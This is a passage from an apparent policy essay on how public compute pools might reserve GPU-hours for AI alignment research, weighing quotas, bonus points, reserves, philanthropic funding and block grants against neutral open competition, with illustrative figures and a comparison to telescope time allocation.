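Some displaced projects would move to other machines, so the hours lost overstate the research lost. But the UK government says that when public machines were oversubscribed, some researchers looked elsewhere and others limited their ambitions. A sponsor should therefore ask whether the displaced projects, as well as the favoured ones, could go ahead without the reserved hours. Taking an hour from a biologist who has no other machine and giving it to an alignment team that could have rented one reduces total research.

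### Five ways to favour alignment

A quota is only one way to give alignment more of the pool. To compare it with others, suppose applicants request 50 million hours in all, including 2.5 million for alignment, and that alignment proposals are as good as the rest on average. In open competition, each group wins a fifth of the hours it requests. These figures are illustrative too, and the table assumes that alignment teams use every hour they win.

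| Instrument | Extra hours for alignment | Hours lost by other users | Added research at 20% to 80% additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 2 million hours | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 to 1,200,000 |
| Extra points worth half a standard deviation | 390,000 | 390,000 | 78,000 to 312,000 |
| Discretionary reserve of 1 million hours, half of it for alignment | 500,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 to 400,000 |
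| Philanthropic funder pays for 1.5 million new hours | 1,500,000 | None | 300,000 to 1,200,000 |
| Block of 1.5 million hours for one alignment group | 1,500,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 to 1,200,000 |

With the quota, the pool would grant 80 per cent of the hours requested for alignment and 17 per cent of the others, so it would fund many alignment proposals that reviewers considered mediocre. If the reserve attracted enough new proposals to double the alignment hours requested, the success rate would fall to 40 per cent and the average funded alignment proposal would be better. A quota therefore suits a field that already has more good proposals than it can fund, or that quickly produces them.

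Extra points have a milder effect. If grades follow a bell curve, adding half a standard deviation to each alignment proposal's grade raises its chance of success from 20 to about 36 per cent. Hours need never go unused, because in a weak year for alignment more awards go to other proposals. But the sponsor can't know in advance how many hours alignment will get. Matching the quota would take a bonus of about 1.8 standard deviations, large enough to override most differences in quality.

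Existing schemes come close to this instrument. Sovereign AI scores companies that want British public compute on strategic relevance, growth prospects, technical quality and need for compute. Its areas of focus include "trust & assurance", so a company working on safety might score slightly higher on strategic relevance. That is still much weaker than a stated number of extra points for alignment.

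A discretionary reserve lets the pool's director ask each team what it would do without the hours. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* used a test of this kind. It required an opportunity "that would not be possible without access to Isambard-AI", though a project could also meet that criterion by being highly ambitious. Applicants also have an incentive to say they have no alternative. A director could check that claim against a team's grants, other awards and recent cloud spending, which is practical for 20 teams but not for 1,000.

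The funder's share is the only one of the five that takes no hours from other users, provided the money buys new capacity. At $1.75 an hour, 1.5 million hours would cost about $2.6 million a year. If the funder instead pays for existing hours, as outside teams paid for beamlines in return for most of the time on them, other users lose 1.5 million hours a year unless the pool uses the money to expand.

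Whether reserved compute adds research also depends on what the funder would otherwise have done with the money. If it would have given alignment researchers the same $2.6 million as grants, they could have chosen between processors and staff, so buying compute for them may have left them worse off. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes a contribution to the Alignment Project that pays for more projects through the existing selection process. Because the Project offers money as well as compute, it avoids giving compute hours to a team that has nobody to use them.

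A block allocation goes to a group that already has staff, which reduces the risk of idle hours. The UK government promised the AI Security Institute its own track partly because the Institute needs to work independently and flexibly, on reliable machines in trusted environments. In the example, the group could plan 75 full training runs over a year without applying separately for each one.

Established groups are also the most likely to have other compute. If this group had already budgeted for a million rented hours, only 500,000 of its 1.5 million hours would be additional. The block would not help outsiders with unusual ideas, who would still compete for the 500,000 hours that alignment projects win without reserved compute.

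### Proposals to favour safety

Several proposals for public compute are based on the idea that the market neglects some kinds of research. In *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, a comment on plans for NAIRR, Cary argued that NAIRR should support work on safety, security, privacy and equity, whatever its commercial potential, and should also serve developers whom the market doesn't adequately support.

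The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* claimed that companies have the resources to research explainability, the study of how AI systems reach their decisions, but prefer to build "shiny products". It said universities have better incentives but lack advanced processors. If so, much of the research done with public compute would not have happened otherwise, because the compute would go to people who want to do the work but can't afford it.

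ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has invited Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, to analyse OpenAI's models during training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who can use it to find faults. Companies evidently value some explainability research, which weakens the claim about incentives. A public pool of compute would add more by supporting research whose findings could embarrass a company or delay a product.

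GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed changes that would help safety research without a quota. Its *Submission to the Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing Initial Findings* recommended letting researchers spend their NAIRR compute budgets on API access to large models. A team could then study a company's model instead of training a smaller one. GovAI also recommended more review for larger compute requests, to reduce the risks from models that researchers build with public resources.

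*What research commons can learn from UBI* discusses a more generous scheme that would give a defined community of AI safety researchers free compute, datasets and models. It compares this to a universal basic income because both would move away from evaluating each claim. Teams would be saved the work of applying, but somebody would still have to decide who belongs to the community. A well-funded member could also use the free compute to replace hours it would otherwise have rented.

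### The case for neutral allocation

Defenders of neutral allocation can argue that researchers know better than sponsors which questions are ready to be answered. A biologist may have found a promising method this year, while an alignment team with a reserved award has only a vague plan. If all proposals were ranked together, the compute could go to the biologist. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* also asks whether national machines will reach poorer institutions and serve computing research outside AI. A large reserve for alignment would leave less compute for both.

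Researchers also disagree about what alignment needs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls for more scrutiny of the field's assumptions and of what society gives up to pursue particular technical approaches. *Expert Survey*, which covers 105 areas of research into AI reliability and security, warns that money may go to the most visible laboratories and popular methods instead of better work that gets less publicity. A GPU quota could make this worse by favouring experiments on large models over theory.

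But the survey responded to disagreement by ranking research areas by importance and tractability, so it supports choosing priorities carefully more than having none. A sponsor could also reserve compute for alignment research broadly and let reviewers with different views of alignment divide it.

A student who chooses alignment because of reserved hours may need them for five years, and a government's priorities can change sooner than that. The Starmer government, which published Britain's compute roadmap in July 2025, left office in 2026, and its successors could shrink the AI Security Institute's track or drop it. NAIRR began with a call for safety research under one president and moved to broader aims under the next. Companies can change their priorities too, although NVIDIA's five-year donation lasts longer than many public awards.

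The case for allocating compute neutrally, through open competition, is strongest when the pool has no other priorities. Recent calls for Britain's AIRR already favour fusion, medicine and materials science, so alignment researchers there can reasonably ask why their subject should be left to open competition. Open competition would also give few compute hours to an important problem that few people yet know how to work on.

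### Where the comparison with telescopes weakens

Unlike an astronomer refused time on Webb, an alignment team refused reserved compute can still run one of the largest experiments described here if it has $35,000 and a willing cloud provider. Awards of GPU-hours to well-funded teams therefore probably support work that would have happened anyway more often than awards of telescope time do. But for the 85 per cent of academics in the 2024 survey who had no cloud budget, GPU-hours may be almost as hard to replace as telescope time.

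AI companies hold far more compute than public pools do, whereas no company owns telescopes that far exceed Webb. The UK government expects public machines to make up only a small share of the country's total compute. For example, a company with a million GPUs would have about 8.8 billion GPU-hours a year. Moving 1 per cent of that time to alignment would provide 88 million GPU-hours, almost nine times the pool in the worked example.

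Inside a company, the effect of reserving compute for safety research also depends on which use gives up the hours. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between customers, capability research and safety research. In this model, taking hours from capability research slows AI development, while taking them from customers does not change its pace. Slower development gives safety researchers more time but prolongs exposure to the risks at each stage.

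In one of Gan's scenarios, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. These numbers follow from assumed risks and are not forecasts. A reserve in a public pool would mostly take computing hours from academic scientists, so it would hardly affect the pace of the leading companies.

Outside researchers still offer things a company's own teams can't easily provide. According to Business Today, OpenAI itself says that independent teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. They can also keep working if a company cuts its safety budget. A small public reserve of compute might therefore support research that a much larger allocation inside a company would not.

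A company's unreleased model may be the closest thing in AI to a unique telescope. Researchers can't rent a substitute, and the owner decides who may study it. ITPro reports that OpenAI chose four organisations to receive deep access to its internal systems, including some unreleased models, source code and training data. A committee independent of the company could choose among outside proposals for such access, much as observatories do for telescope time. Researchers would then be given reserved time with the model, and would need processors only to run their experiments.
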